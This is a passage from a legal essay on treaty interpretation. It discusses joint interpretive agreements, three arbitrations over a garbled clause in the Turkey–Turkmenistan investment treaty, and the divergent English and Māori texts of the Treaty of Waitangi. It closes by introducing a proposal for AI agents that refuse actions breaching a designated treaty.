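Employers and workers helped to write the Convention, but they are not parties to it, and only the parties' conduct counts. Decades of objections by employers therefore could not count as opposing practice, while a 2015 statement by the governments on the ILO's governing body helped to confirm the Court's reading. A group can thus help to negotiate a text and then have no formal say in how its meaning develops. *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer in July 2026, describes the opinion as a turning point but probably not the end of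 the discussion.

### Whether a joint interpretation binds a court

In each of these cases the Court had to decide whether the parties had agreed on an interpretation. A different question arises when they plainly have agreed but a court thinks their reading is wrong. Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a leading textbook, stated in 1905 that once the parties choose an interpretation, "no other has any basis", and most lawyers long took this for granted.

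Zarbiyev, a professor at the Geneva Graduate Institute, found little legal basis for this view. The Vienna Convention requires only that an interpreter take a subsequent agreement "into account", and Article 31 does not rank its elements. The precedent lawyers usually cite, a 1923 opinion on the border between Poland and Czechoslovakia, concerned a conference interpreting its own earlier decision. The International Court has never held that a joint interpretation is conclusive.

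In Zarbiyev's account, the parties' authority over a treaty's meaning rested on the conditions in which states made treaties. Most treaties were bilateral bargains that no outside court was likely to interpret. Interpreters were supposed to look for the parties' common intention, which nobody could plausibly claim to know better than the parties did. Since then, the text has become the starting point for interpretation, international courts and campaign groups have offered rival interpretations, and states have made treaties that give rights to individuals and investors.

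The Commission's 2018 commentary states that joint interpretations "are not necessarily legally binding". Zarbiyev (2024), in *Are Joint Interpretive Agreements Conclusive?*, criticises the Commission's reasoning. Zarbiyev finds it hard to believe the Commission's claim that its 1966 phrase about reading a later agreement into the treaty did not quite mean that the agreement was conclusive. The Commission also dismissed the older view as "erroneous" without naming the eminent scholars who held it, and did not explain why it had written in 2011 that an agreed interpretation "prevails".

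Several members protested during the debates, among them Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office. Only two governments, Greece and Poland, objected. Nolte reported that most states agreed, but Zarbiyev notes that some of the states Nolte listed, including the United Kingdom, had instead accepted that an agreement need not be legally binding in form for an interpreter to consider it. That does not settle how much weight the interpreter must give it.

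The main argument for treating a joint interpretation as conclusive is that the parties could amend the treaty anyway. A judge who overrules their shared reading replaces what they consented to with something none of them accepts. The international lawyer James Crawford argued that the parties "own the treaty" and that others may not question how they use that right.

The best arguments against letting states settle a treaty's meaning after signature concern people outside the agreement. In 2001 the United States, Canada and Mexico issued joint notes on the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement while investors had claims pending under it. A government being sued may in this way help to rewrite the rule that decides its own case, which the investor cannot do. Arbitrators have disagreed about how much weight such interpretations deserve. One tribunal said in 2003 that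 there could be no "more authentic and authoritative source" than the notes on what the parties had meant. Another, in a 2019 case against Hungary, held that the general principle of legal certainty limits states' control over their treaties. Parliaments also have an interest, because they approved the original text and may never see an interpretation that officials adopt later.

These arguments are weaker when the parties adopt an interpretation before any dispute arises and the treaty's wording allows it. A court then has no claimant to protect from a mid-case change, and little reason to prefer its own reading. Drafters can also decide in advance whether such interpretations will bind a court. The North American agreement made its commission's interpretations binding on tribunals, so the dispute was mostly about whether the 2001 notes were really interpretations and whether they could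 affect claims already under way.

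## One clause, three rulings: investment claims against Turkmenistan

If the parties have not agreed on what a treaty means, the result depends on how arbitrators or judges apply Articles 31 to 33. Usually no one can tell whether a different bench would have reached the same answer. One clause in the 1992 investment treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan comes close to a test, because three tribunals interpreted it between 2012 and 2016, each relying on those articles.

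### A sentence with a word too many

Investment treaties let a company from one state bring claims against another state directly before arbitrators. Turkey signed four of them in five days in the spring of 1992, while its prime minister toured the newly independent Turkic republics of Central Asia. The last was with Turkmenistan, on 2 May.

If negotiation has not settled a dispute within six months, Article VII(2) lets the investor choose arbitration at the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), before an ad hoc tribunal under United Nations rules, or at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris. In English, the sentence ends with a condition: "provided that, if the investor concerned has brought the dispute before the courts" of the state it is suing "and a final award has not been rendered within one year".

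The phrase "provided that" introduces a condition. The word "if" then opens a second condition, which needs a consequence, but the sentence stops without one. Deleting either of two words repairs the grammar:

- Without "if", the investor may go to arbitration provided that it has sued in the local courts and has had no final decision within a year. Going to the local courts first is compulsory.
- Without "and", the investor may go to arbitration provided that, if it has sued in the local courts, they have not given a final decision within a year. An investor that never sued there can ignore the condition.

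The choice mattered because none of the three claimants, all Turkish construction businesses, had first taken its claim to the Turkmen courts. In the second case, Turkmenistan also argued that a local judgment within the year would end the right to arbitrate. On that reading, a state's own judges could block arbitration by deciding quickly.

The states had signed the treaty in English and Russian. The closing words of the English text refer to two authentic copies, in Russian and English. The Russian text also refers to two, but then lists four languages: Turkish, Turkmen, English and Russian. Turkmenistan relied on this list, because the Turkish version that Turkey published in 1995 plainly makes recourse to the local courts compulsory. But nobody could produce a signed Turkish copy, or a Turkmen copy of any kind, and all three tribunals held that only the English and Russian texts were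 authentic.

### Kılıç: the Russian text and the treaties signed that week

Kılıç, a company from Istanbul, filed the first of the three claims in December 2009. In ICSID's *Decision on Article VII.2 of the Turkey-Turkmenistan Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2012), issued on 7 May, the tribunal held unanimously that the clause requires an investor to go to the local courts first.

The tribunal began with the Russian text, where the disputed phrase is "pri uslovii, esli". Turkmenistan's translators had first translated this word for word as "on the condition that, if", which has the same defect as the English text. Three days before the hearing, Turkmenistan filed a new version without "if". The translators explained that "esli" merely completes the Russian phrase and doesn't add a second condition. Turkmenistan's lawyer said that six Russian speakers in his office, who knew nothing of the case,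 had all read the clause as mandatory, and he invited the arbitrators to appoint their own translator. The arbitrators proposed to do so, but Kılıç objected, so they decided on the evidence they had. They accepted the revised translation and found the Russian text clear.

The English text was harder to interpret. Jaklin Kornfilt, a linguist called by Turkmenistan, testified that "provided that" and "if" would not normally appear together, and that "and" makes sense only if the requirement is mandatory. William Park, one of the arbitrators, asked whether any linguistic principle favoured deleting one word over the other. She could not state one, but she leaned towards deleting "if", since "provided that" already expresses a condition.

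The tribunal found that Article 31 left the English text ambiguous or obscure, so it turned to Article 32 and considered the circumstances in which the treaty was concluded. The four treaties of that week had substantially the same English clause. The treaty with Kazakhstan, signed a day earlier, also had an authentic Turkish text, which was mandatory, as was the official Turkish translation of the Turkmenistan treaty. The tribunal added that Article 33(4) would have led to the same result, because only a mandatory reading fits both an unclear text and a plainly mandatory one. The majority in the Young Loan arbitration had reconciled its texts in a similar way.

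The weakest part of this reasoning is its use of the Turkish translation. Turkey made the translation for its own ratification, and no Turkmen official is known to have approved it. Turkey's government had also sent its parliament an explanatory note that described going to the local courts as optional. The tribunal acknowledged the note but held that the later publication of the translation "trumped" it, although both documents came from Turkey. The Kazakhstan treaty was better evidence, but it showed only what a different pair of states had signed.

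The tribunal had stronger grounds for dismissing an earlier ruling that supported Kılıç's position. In 2008 the arbitrators in *Rumeli*, a case against Kazakhstan, had read the same clause as optional in English and Russian. They gave no reasons and set aside the Turkish text, which was authentic in that treaty.

In July 2013 the tribunal dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction. The majority relied on Article 26 of the ICSID Convention, which allows a state to require investors to use local remedies as a condition of its consent to arbitration. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, Kılıç had claimed 300 million dollars, and an attempt to annul the award failed.

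### Sehil: two ambiguous texts and an optional clause

The claimants in the second case, the Turkish citizen Muhammet Çap and the company Sehil, had better evidence of how the treaty came about. Zergül Özbilgiç, who had been a junior lawyer in the Turkish office responsible for investment treaties, testified that her team wrote the draft in English. Turkey sent it to its embassy in Moscow in March 1992, and officials of the Turkic republics there translated it into Russian. No real negotiation followed, and Turkmenistan's only request was to remove a provision that would have made the English text prevail if the versions differed. Turkey prepared its own translation months after the signing.

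The tribunal relied on this history in ICSID's *Decision on Respondent's Objection to Jurisdiction under Article VII(2)* (2015). It reasoned that the Russian text, as a translation of an ambiguous original, was likely to be ambiguous too. Turkmenistan's linguist, Boris Gasparov, categorically denied any ambiguity and said "pri uslovii, esli" means "provided that", although he conceded that the phrase was tautological. The claimants' linguist, Sergey Tyulenev, thought a careful drafter would have written "pri uslovii, chto" for a mandatory condition and "pri uslovii, chto, esli" for an optional one, and that the actual wording blurred the two. The tribunal preferred Tyulenev's view, noting that Turkmenistan's own translators had originally included "if" in the Kılıç case, which suggested that a competent reader of Russian could understand the phrase that way.

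The tribunal looked first at the context to resolve the ambiguity, and did not go to Article 32. The opening words of the clause let the investor choose between the forms of arbitration after six months. The tribunal also cited Park's 2013 separate opinion, written a year after he joined the unanimous ruling in Kılıç. In it, he called the mandatory reading "a pathology" because one sentence would both permit arbitration after six months and require a wait of twelve.

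The tribunal then turned to the treaty's purpose. The two states say in the preamble that "fair and equitable treatment" of investment is desirable for keeping a "stable framework". The arbitrators thought that forcing investors into the local courts, with the expense and delay involved, would be neither fair and equitable nor stable. They concluded in February 2015 that using the local courts was optional.

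The tribunal examined the supplementary evidence only for completeness and found little use for it. The Turkish translation contained a phrase about local procedures and laws that appears in neither authentic text, and it contradicted Turkey's own note to parliament. The tribunal found Özbilgiç's account of what Turkey had wanted interesting but did not rely on it, because one state's subjective intent was not decisive.

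Several steps in this reasoning are open to question. The opening words let the investor choose among three kinds of arbitration, but they do not show that the investor may start any of them without going to court first. The two waiting periods need not clash, since the Kılıç tribunal counted the year from the day the investor sued. The argument from the preamble is weaker still, because Article 26 of the ICSID Convention, which the tribunal making that argument quoted, permits the kind of requirement that it found inconsistent with fair treatment.

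The tribunal's own survey of other treaties undermines its inference about translations. The Turkey–Hungary treaty has the same defective English, but the clause is apparently mandatory in Hungarian and optional in Turkish. In the Turkey–Switzerland treaty, it is optional in French and mandatory in Turkish. Several translators had therefore turned the same bad sentence into clear ones with different meanings, and the Russian translator may have done the same.

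The tribunal said it had heard more witnesses and experts than its predecessor. It also thought the Kılıç tribunal appeared to have treated the Russian text as the original. The 2012 decision does not support this. The parties in Kılıç had disagreed about whether the negotiators used an English or a Turkish text, and that tribunal said the answer did not matter.

### İçkale: compulsory courts, but the claim goes ahead

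The third tribunal issued its award on 8 March 2016. Kornfilt again preferred to remove "if". Patricia Palmer, a linguist called by the company İçkale, would have removed "and", which she considered the smallest possible change. Georgia Green, called by Turkmenistan, thought the English clause supported no particular interpretation. The arbitrators declined to choose a correction because they had to interpret the treaty the states had signed and had no power to correct it.

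The majority found the English clause obscure under Article 31 and turned to Article 32, as the Kılıç tribunal had done, but the supplementary material did not settle the meaning. The Turkish translation and the note to parliament contradicted each other, and Özbilgiç had not attended the meetings at which the states agreed and signed the treaty. The company argued that Turkey must have wanted direct access to arbitration for its investors. The majority replied that an investment treaty is reciprocal, so Turkey was also exposing itself to claims by Turkmen investors and had a reason to want the local courts involved.

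That left the Russian text, on which Gasparov testified again and gave the same opinion as before. He compared the Russian phrase with the French "qu'est-ce que c'est", which is tautological when taken apart but clear as a whole. The majority found his testimony compelling. It saw no evidence from 1992 that the Russian text was translated from the English, and thought that a translation would not matter, since both texts were authentic and the meaning of each had to be established separately. It concluded that the Russian text was mandatory and adopted that meaning for the treaty. Carolyn Lamm, one of the three arbitrators, dissented from this part of the reasoning.

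IISD's *Turkey–Turkmenistan BIT* (2016) reports that the tribunal found the claims admissible even though the company had not used the local courts, then dismissed them on the merits. Philippe Sands, who had also sat on the Kılıç tribunal, dissented on admissibility. He emphasised Article 26 of the ICSID Convention, as the Kılıç majority had done.

### Where the tribunals parted

| | Kılıç (2012) | Sehil (2015) | İçkale (2016) |
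|---|---|---|---|
| English text | ambiguous or obscure | ambiguous | obscure |
| Russian text | mandatory | ambiguous | mandatory |
| Turkish translation | supports the mandatory reading | little or no weight | inconclusive |
| Decisive material | related treaties and Turkish texts | context and purpose | the Russian text |
| Local courts first? | yes | no | yes |
| Outcome | no jurisdiction | claims proceeded | claims proceeded but failed |

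The tribunals first disagreed about what the Russian words mean. This is a question of fact about a language, and the Vienna Convention has no procedure for answering it. Article 33(3) presumes that both texts have the same meaning, but this doesn't help until someone has established what each text means. All three tribunals relied on linguists and translators the parties had chosen, and Gasparov's evidence failed to persuade one tribunal but persuaded the next.

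The tribunals also disagreed about when to move from Article 31 to Article 32. All three agreed that grammar could not resolve the English text. The Sehil tribunal then settled the meaning from context and purpose, while the other two treated the text as unclear and turned to supplementary means. Neither article specifies how unclear a text must be before an interpreter may do that, or how much an interpreter should first try to draw from a short preamble.

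Differences in the evidence explain part of the disagreement, especially between Kılıç and the later cases. They explain much less of the difference between the 2015 and 2016 rulings, because Özbilgiç, Gasparov, Green and Kornfilt gave evidence in both cases.

### Whether the rules decide anything

Rulings like these support an old complaint that interpreters use the rules of interpretation to justify results they reached by other means. Hersch Lauterpacht, one of Waldock's predecessors as special rapporteur on treaties, wrote in 1949 that judges often do this. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi developed a more radical version in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989). An interpreter is supposed to find out what the parties intended, but can know this only from the text, the parties' conduct, or the treaty's purpose. Each of these must also be interpreted, usually by reference to what the parties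 intended. On this view the reasoning is circular, and the interpreter has to make a choice that the rules do not dictate.

The Sehil tribunal's use of the preamble fits this description well. Nearly every investment treaty has similar language about fairness and stability, and a tribunal that preferred the mandatory reading could have said that orderly use of the local courts promotes stability. The Kılıç tribunal's treatment of Turkey's two conflicting documents looks similar. In both cases, the cited rule does not explain why the tribunal argued one way rather than the other. Eight experienced arbitrators could not settle the meaning of one sentence, so when language models read disputed wording inconsistently, the proper comparison is with human disagreement of this kind.

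Defenders of the rules can answer that a method may be useful without dictating a single answer. Here it narrowed the dispute. The tribunals agreed that there were two authentic texts, that neither prevailed, and that what Turkish officials later said about the clause could not settle its meaning. They all rejected the reading that the condition applied only to arbitration in Paris, although the layout of the Russian text suggests it. That left two meanings, and the wording allowed either.

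The rules also made each tribunal say which text it was reading, under which article and with what evidence, so critics can find the weak steps, as later tribunals did. The *Rumeli* tribunal, by contrast, announced its result without reasons, and the Kılıç tribunal gave that ruling no weight. Published reasons can't prove what really motivated a ruling, but having to write them down makes some results harder to defend than others.

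These cases also make interpretation look more uncertain than it usually is. Parties rarely spend years arguing about a clause whose meaning is plain, so the clauses that reach tribunals tend to be unclear, and this one was also ungrammatical. Part of the disagreement was avoidable. If the Kılıç tribunal had appointed an independent Russian translator, as it planned, the later tribunals would at least have had a neutral opinion on the phrase they disagreed about.

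That is little help to an investor deciding whether to sue. Turkmenistan reported costs of more than 3.5 million dollars in the Sehil case by April 2014, before the tribunal had ruled on the clause. The case ended with ICSID's *Award* (2021), nine years after the claimants filed it, and UNCTAD's *Çap and Sehil v. Turkmenistan* lists the result as a win for the state. In September 1992, four months after the signing, the Turkish treaty office proposed corrections to grammatical and typing errors in the treaties with the Turkic states. Özbilgiç testified that neither government had thought "provided that, if" was a mistake.

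## Versions that record different bargains: the Treaty of Waitangi

In the Turkmenistan cases, the arbitrators argued over a sentence that made poor sense in English and, on some views, in Russian too. By contrast, the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, are each fairly clear, but they seem to give different answers about who would rule New Zealand.

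### A translation made overnight

Britain had treated New Zealand as independent since the 1830s, and in an 1835 declaration northern chiefs had claimed sole authority to make law in their territories. By 1839 a private company was shipping settlers to the islands. The British government sent a naval captain, William Hobson, to obtain sovereignty from the chiefs by consent.

The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti* (2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. Hobson reached the Bay of Islands on 29 January 1840, apparently without a draft treaty. James Busby, until then Britain's official representative there, thought Hobson's notes inadequate because they contained no guarantee of Māori land, so he wrote one. At 4 p.m. on 4 February, Hobson took the English draft to Henry Williams, the senior Anglican missionary in the area, and asked for a Māori version by the next morning.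 Williams's son Edward, who was 21 and had grown up speaking the local dialect, helped him. Busby changed one word at breakfast, and the meeting began on his lawn at noon.

Hobson read the treaty aloud in English and Williams read it in Māori. The chiefs debated whether to accept a governor, but they did not negotiate the wording with the Crown. More than 40 signed the next day. Missionaries, officials and traders then took copies around the coast, and over about six months more than 500 chiefs signed at some 50 meetings. Only 39 of them signed an English sheet, at Waikato Heads and Manukau Harbour, because that was the text the Crown's agents offered them there. Some important inland leaders refused to sign anything. In May, while chiefs were still signing, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country.

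The Crown was careless even with its own English version. Hobson sent his superiors four English copies with two different preambles, and one copy left out the forests and fisheries. When officials in London printed both texts in 1841, they labelled the Māori one "Treaty" and the English one "Translation", although Williams had translated the Māori text from Hobson's English draft.

### The two texts side by side

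| | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | protect the chiefs' "just Rights and Property"; establish civil government | preserve their *rangatiratanga* (chieftainship) and land; establish *kāwanatanga* (government) |
| Article 1 | chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | chiefs give the Queen complete *kāwanatanga* over their lands |
| Article 2, guarantee | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *tino rangatiratanga* (unqualified chieftainship) over lands, villages and all *taonga* (treasures) |
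| Article 2, land sales | Crown has the "exclusive right of Preemption" | chiefs let the Queen buy land that its owners wish to sell, at an agreed price |
| Article 3 | royal protection and the rights of British subjects | much the same |

Missionaries had made *kāwanatanga* from *kāwana*, their spelling of "governor". Māori knew of governors from dealings with New South Wales and from the Bible, in which Pontius Pilate is a *kāwana*. A former bishop told the Tribunal that the word and its derivative occur in about 160 verses, usually for someone who serves a higher ruler. Missionaries had used *rangatiratanga* for the kingdom of God. Williams had also translated the 1835 declaration. It used *mana* for the chiefs' sovereign power and *kāwanatanga* only for a function of government that others could exercise under the chiefs' authority.

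A chief who heard Williams's version could reasonably conclude that the Queen would get a governor's powers and that he would keep the greater authority. But a reader of the English version would conclude that the Queen had acquired supreme power and the chiefs had kept their property.

Settlers noticed the difference almost at once, and several people translated the Māori text back into English. In most of their versions from the 1840s to the 1870s, the chiefs give up "government" and keep their "full" or "entire" chieftainship. The main exception was Busby, who helped write the English text and used "sovereignty" and "possession". In 1869 Thomas Young of the government's Native Department made a new Māori translation of the English text. He used *rangatiratanga* for the power the chiefs ceded, although the text most of them signed used that word for what they kept.

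### Article 33 as an exercise

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention does not govern the Treaty of Waitangi. The Convention is not retroactive and covers only treaties between states. When the International Court recognised Article 33(4) as custom in *LaGrand*, it did not suggest that the custom existed in 1840. Still, the treaty's two texts show how far the article can help an interpreter.

The interpreter must first know which texts are authentic. In *Treaty of Waitangi “principles”*, a commentary, the lawyer Judd argues that the Māori text is the only treaty and that the earlier English documents are drafts. Hobson's words support this, because he described the signatures added after 6 February as mere testimonials of adherence to the original, which was in Māori. On this view there is nothing to reconcile, and the English drafts are only preparatory work. However, Hobson and 39 chiefs signed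 an English sheet, and the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975 includes both texts. The Act created the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown. It requires the Tribunal to determine the meaning of the treaty "as embodied in the 2 texts" and to decide issues raised by their differences, but Parliament did not specify how.

If both texts are authentic, an interpreter can at least make progress with the clause on land sales. The Crown meant "pre-emption" as a right to be the only buyer. Ruth Ross, the historian whose 1972 article turned attention to the Māori text, objected that the word ordinarily means a right to the first offer. The legal scholar Paul McHugh found ample precedent for the Crown's sense in dealings with indigenous peoples, but accepted that the chiefs may well have understood the ordinary one. Under Article 31(4) the Crown would have to prove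 its special meaning, and there is no record that Hobson explained it even to his translator. The ordinary meaning is also closer to the Māori text, which has no equivalent of "exclusive". In the English text, that word need only mean that nobody else had the same right.

The same approach fails with sovereignty. The majority in the Young Loan arbitration chose the narrow meaning that all three texts could bear. In the Treaty of Waitangi that meaning would be government, since governing is part of being sovereign. But in the English text the chiefs cede *all* their sovereign powers, "absolutely and without reservation", and a reader can't limit the cession to some of those powers without ignoring these words.

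The historian Paul Moon gives a different reason for thinking that the two versions essentially agree. He argues that recent research on colonial policy shows that Britain wanted jurisdiction over its own subjects in New Zealand and did not intend to govern Māori. Evidence from the time makes this hard to accept. In the same month as the signing at Waitangi, George Gipps, the governor of New South Wales, drew up a treaty for chiefs who were visiting Sydney. Gipps had just discussed Hobson's instructions with him, and his draft gave the Queen "absolute Sovereignty in and over the said Native Chiefs, their Tribes and country". The chiefs did not return to sign it. Moon had also argued earlier, with Sabine Fenton, that Williams mistranslated the English to make it palatable to the chiefs, which presupposes that the versions differed in a way that mattered.

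Other historians bring the Māori text closer to the English. Michael Belgrave thinks *kāwanatanga* was a practical choice, because the chiefs spent the meeting debating whether to have a governor and what powers he would hold. Lyndsay Head argues that *tino rangatiratanga* referred to land and resources. She finds it hard to believe that Williams would transfer sovereignty in one article and return a general Māori authority in the next. Head's reading makes the articles consistent with each other, but it requires *rangatiratanga* to mean little more than ownership. Yet as early as April 1840, Hobson issued a proclamation that called the Queen's own authority her *rangatiratanga*.

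That leaves the treaty's object and purpose. The preamble is the obvious place to find these, but the two preambles differ in the same way as the articles. According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*, a general guide to the texts, the English preamble stresses peace, order and provision for British settlement, while in the Māori one the Queen's main promises are to secure chieftainship and land. A general enough description can cover both. The Waikato Regional Council's *Meaning of the Treaty* describes an exchange in which Māori gave the Crown rights to govern and the Crown guaranteed their interests and status. That description is fair, but it leaves out the disputed point, whether the Crown could make law for Māori communities without their agreement.

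Perhaps the two texts cannot be reconciled because the parties never agreed on a common bargain. Historians have often asked why Williams did not translate "sovereignty" as *mana*. Judith Binney replied that it would have been "insane" to ask the chiefs to sign that away, and the lawyer Moana Jackson argues that no tribe could cede an authority it had inherited from its ancestors. If they are right, few chiefs, if any, would have signed an accurate translation of Article 1.

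In that case Shelton would let a tribunal leave the parties without a common obligation. That might be tolerable between two states that each govern their own territory. In New Zealand the Crown already governs, so Māori would lose the treaty's guarantees and the Crown would lose very little. The Vienna Convention's separate articles on error and fraud have the same drawback, since a party uses them to get out of a treaty, not to enforce it.

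### Other ways to choose between the texts

Readers of the treaty have therefore used tools that Articles 31 to 33 either omit or treat as secondary. The best known is *contra proferentem*, a contract law rule for resolving doubt against the party that supplied the wording. The anthropologist Anne Salmond argued in Newsroom (2023) that it fits this case because both the drafters of the English text and its translators were acting for the Crown.

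In a 2022 handout, the campaign group Treaty People goes further and claims that international law gives precedence to the Māori text under this rule. That is wrong, because the Vienna Convention contains no such rule, and *contra proferentem* settles the meaning of ambiguous words but does not rank one language above another. The Tribunal took its approach from American courts, relying in reports of 1983 and 1985 on an 1899 United States Supreme Court ruling that judges should read treaties with Native Americans as the Native Americans would naturally have understood them. *The contra proferentem rule in the reports of the Waitangi Tribunal*, a survey of the rule's later use, argues that circumstances in New Zealand were too different for the borrowing to work. It holds that the treaty is essentially the Māori text, so an interpreter should read it as a Māori document and does not need a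 rule against the drafter.

This leads to a simpler preference for the version that people signed and understood. More than nine in ten of the chiefs who signed did so on a Māori text. The preference has a sound basis in consent, which was also Fitzmaurice's main concern in *Golder*, because people can hardly agree to a clause in a language they do not know. That basis is weaker for the 39 who signed the English sheet. What they agreed to depends on what someone told them, as it does to some degree for everyone who signed.

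Some historians regard the spoken exchanges as the real agreement. Felton Mathew, a surveyor on Hobson's staff, wrote in his journal that under the treaty the chiefs would cede sovereignty but keep "full power over their own people". Te Kemara, the first chief to speak, said he might accept a governor who was his equal but not one placed above him. At a later meeting another chief, Makoare Taonui, asked for Hobson's speech in writing. Hobson replied that the treaty was in writing and that copies would be available, but the treaty did not contain all the promises he had made aloud. At the same meeting, Mohi Tāwhai said that "our sayings will sink to the bottom like a stone".

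He was largely right about the record. Nobody is known to have written an account in Māori at the time. The longest report, by the mission printer William Colenso, rests on notes that he expanded for publication 50 years later. Under the Vienna rules this material would normally count only as a supplementary means of interpretation. But an assurance that both sides accepted might qualify as an agreement made in connection with the treaty, because Article 31(2) does not require such an agreement to be in writing. The assurance would then be part of the context from the start.

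New Zealand's courts and Parliament mostly avoid choosing between the texts. Since 1975, statutes have referred to the "principles of the Treaty", which courts and the Tribunal have worked out. They include partnership between Crown and Māori and the Crown's duty to actively protect Māori interests. Judges have warned against reading the treaty with the austerity of "tabulated legalism". The method is workable because a principle can draw on both versions, but the principles appear in neither text, so a government that dislikes them can propose to define them differently.

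### The 2014 finding on sovereignty

In November 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal reported on claims from the far north, where the first signings took place. *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) summarises its conclusion that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 did not give up authority to make and enforce law over their own people and territories. The Tribunal found that they agreed a governor could control British subjects, and that they expected to be his equals, with a different sphere of influence. Where the two populations mixed, the parties would settle questions of authority case by case.

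The Tribunal accepted that Britain had meant to acquire sovereignty over everyone. The decisive point was that Hobson and his agents had not explained this, although they had a duty to be clear because they had drafted and presented the treaty. The Tribunal held that the agreement was what the chiefs assented to on the basis of the proposals and assurances they heard. The WTO's Appellate Body reasoned similarly in the gambling dispute, when it held the United States to the words that other governments could see. The chiefs at Waitangi had Williams's words and Hobson's promises, and Britain's private intention did not override these, just as the United States' private intention did not override its published words.

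The finding is narrower than the headlines suggested, covering about 115 signatures from three meetings, all on Māori-language sheets. The Tribunal did not consider how or when the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises now. Claimants nevertheless predicted a radical change in how New Zealand is governed, the Northern Advocate reported. Waatea News' *Sovereignty finding sparks strong response* (2014) reports that Christopher Finlayson, the minister responsible for treaty negotiations, replied that the Crown's sovereignty was a fact that the finding did not change. His position is compatible with the finding, since a state may hold power today even if it did not obtain it through the consent it once claimed. But Hobson's proclamation of sovereignty over the North Island had relied on that consent.

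The Tribunal had taken the other view in earlier reports, as the NZ Herald noted. It also had to reject the interpretations of Head, Belgrave and others, some of whom had criticised historians and previous Tribunals for reading modern political concerns into 1840. The strongest textual argument for their view is Article 1, in which the chiefs gave the Queen *all* the government of *their lands*. Williams's text does not limit this to settlers, and his 1847 account of what he told the meeting also describes a surrender "for ever" of the government of the country. Article 3 also makes more sense if Māori would come under the Queen's law in some way, because it gives them the same rights as her English subjects.

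These points show that the chiefs accepted more than a consul for foreigners, and they suggest that the text separates the two spheres of authority less neatly than the Tribunal described. They do not show that the chiefs accepted British supremacy, because the next article promised them unqualified chieftainship over the same lands. The finding that the Crown failed to obtain an informed cession is therefore better supported than the account of what the two sides agreed instead.

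The Tribunal's recommendations on such claims do not bind the government. In December 2022 the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the treaty's principles in the north between 1840 and 1900. A further report in December 2025 recommended a law requiring local authorities to make partnership agreements with Māori, according to Te Ao Māori News (2025).

### Rewriting the principles

In November 2024 David Seymour, leader of the ACT party, introduced the Treaty Principles Bill to Parliament. It would have defined the treaty's principles in statute, subject to a referendum. ACT claimed that the existing principles distorted the original treaty and gave people unequal rights. Submissions on the bill often cited the 2014 finding. ACT's coalition partners supported the bill only at its first reading, and Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025.

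The National Party's coalition agreement with New Zealand First had already committed the government to a less conspicuous change, a review of laws that mention the principles. Some of these laws require officials to "give effect to" the principles and others only to "have regard to" them. In February 2026 the Cabinet decided that no clause should require officials to do more than "take into account" the principles, so an official could consider the treaty and then decide as before. Te Ao Māori News' *Government set to reduce Treaty in legislation to lowest possible standard* (2026) explains that lawyers widely consider this the weakest of the existing standards.

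Paul Goldsmith, the minister in charge, said the aim was consistency. The wording of the statutes does vary a good deal, but the government could have made it consistent at any level and chose the lowest. At the end of July 2026 the Tribunal found that the Cabinet had acted without consulting Māori, called the planned reforms "a significant constitutional regression" and recommended an immediate pause. Ministers refused (Te Ao Māori News, *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review*, 2026), although Goldsmith had told tribal leaders in May that there was no time to enact the reforms before the election. In mid-September Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026) described three new bills targeting treaty references, while the government was passing other legislation under urgency.

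### Equal texts, unequal parties

Several sections of New Zealand's education law refer to te Tiriti, the Māori name for the treaty. One proposal in the review would change these references to include both texts, and the Cabinet has agreed to it, according to Te Ao Māori News' *'Major breach'* (2026). This sounds even-handed, and Article 33(1) would require it of a treaty whose parties had authenticated two versions.

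Equal authority is fair when each party has had a real chance to check its own version and object to the other. The creditor governments in the Young Loan case had that chance, and the Mexican and Slovak legislators could at least read their own versions. At Waitangi, the Crown's agents wrote both texts. Many Māori could read their own language by then, but the chiefs had no written copy before the meeting. Most of the chiefs knew little or no English, and the English text relied on a legal idea that, according to the linguist Bruce Biggs, takes lawyers whole books to define. As a result, only the Crown's side could have noticed that the versions differed.

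Under those conditions, reconciling the texts favours the drafter. If an interpreter looks for a meaning between the two, a larger claim in the Crown's version moves the result further in the Crown's favour. This is true even if Williams was honest, as Belgrave and several other historians believe, and had too little time for a nearly impossible task. A better rule would place the risk of a discrepancy on the party that could have discovered it. This rule would be narrower than *contra proferentem*, because it would not apply to two states that had each checked their own text. It would not require proof of bad faith.

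Later conduct cannot easily repair the defect either. The Crown has governed for more than 180 years, and some Māori protesters seemed to accept that their ancestors had ceded sovereignty. In 1922 the Māori politician Āpirana Ngata told readers that this had happened, and advised those who disliked the result to blame their ancestors. As subsequent practice, this is poor evidence of agreement if, as the Tribunal suspected, many of those protesters accepted the Crown's account because they needed its help.

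## A proposal for AI agents that interpret treaties

In the disputes so far, people interpreted the treaties, usually years after someone had acted on one reading of them. Maas and Olasunkanmi's paper *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that would interpret a treaty before acting. A single agent might make tens of thousands of such decisions a year, and most would never come before a judge.

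### An agent that refuses to breach a treaty

An AI agent is a system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, then plans and acts on its own, for instance by searching the web or operating software. A treaty-following agent would carry out its state's instructions but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. Such agents would do economic, logistical, military or intelligence work, and would interpret treaties only to keep their own conduct lawful. The idea comes from law-following AI, an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for agents that refuse to break the law in general.

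Maas and Olasunkanmi call the designated treaty an AI-guiding treaty. For now they limit the proposal to new agreements about AI. Such an agreement might forbid cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, limit the automation of AI research, or require a leading state to share the benefits of AI. They leave existing treaties on trade or human rights for later, reasoning that if the idea fails for treaties written with AI agents in mind, it will probably fail for existing ones.

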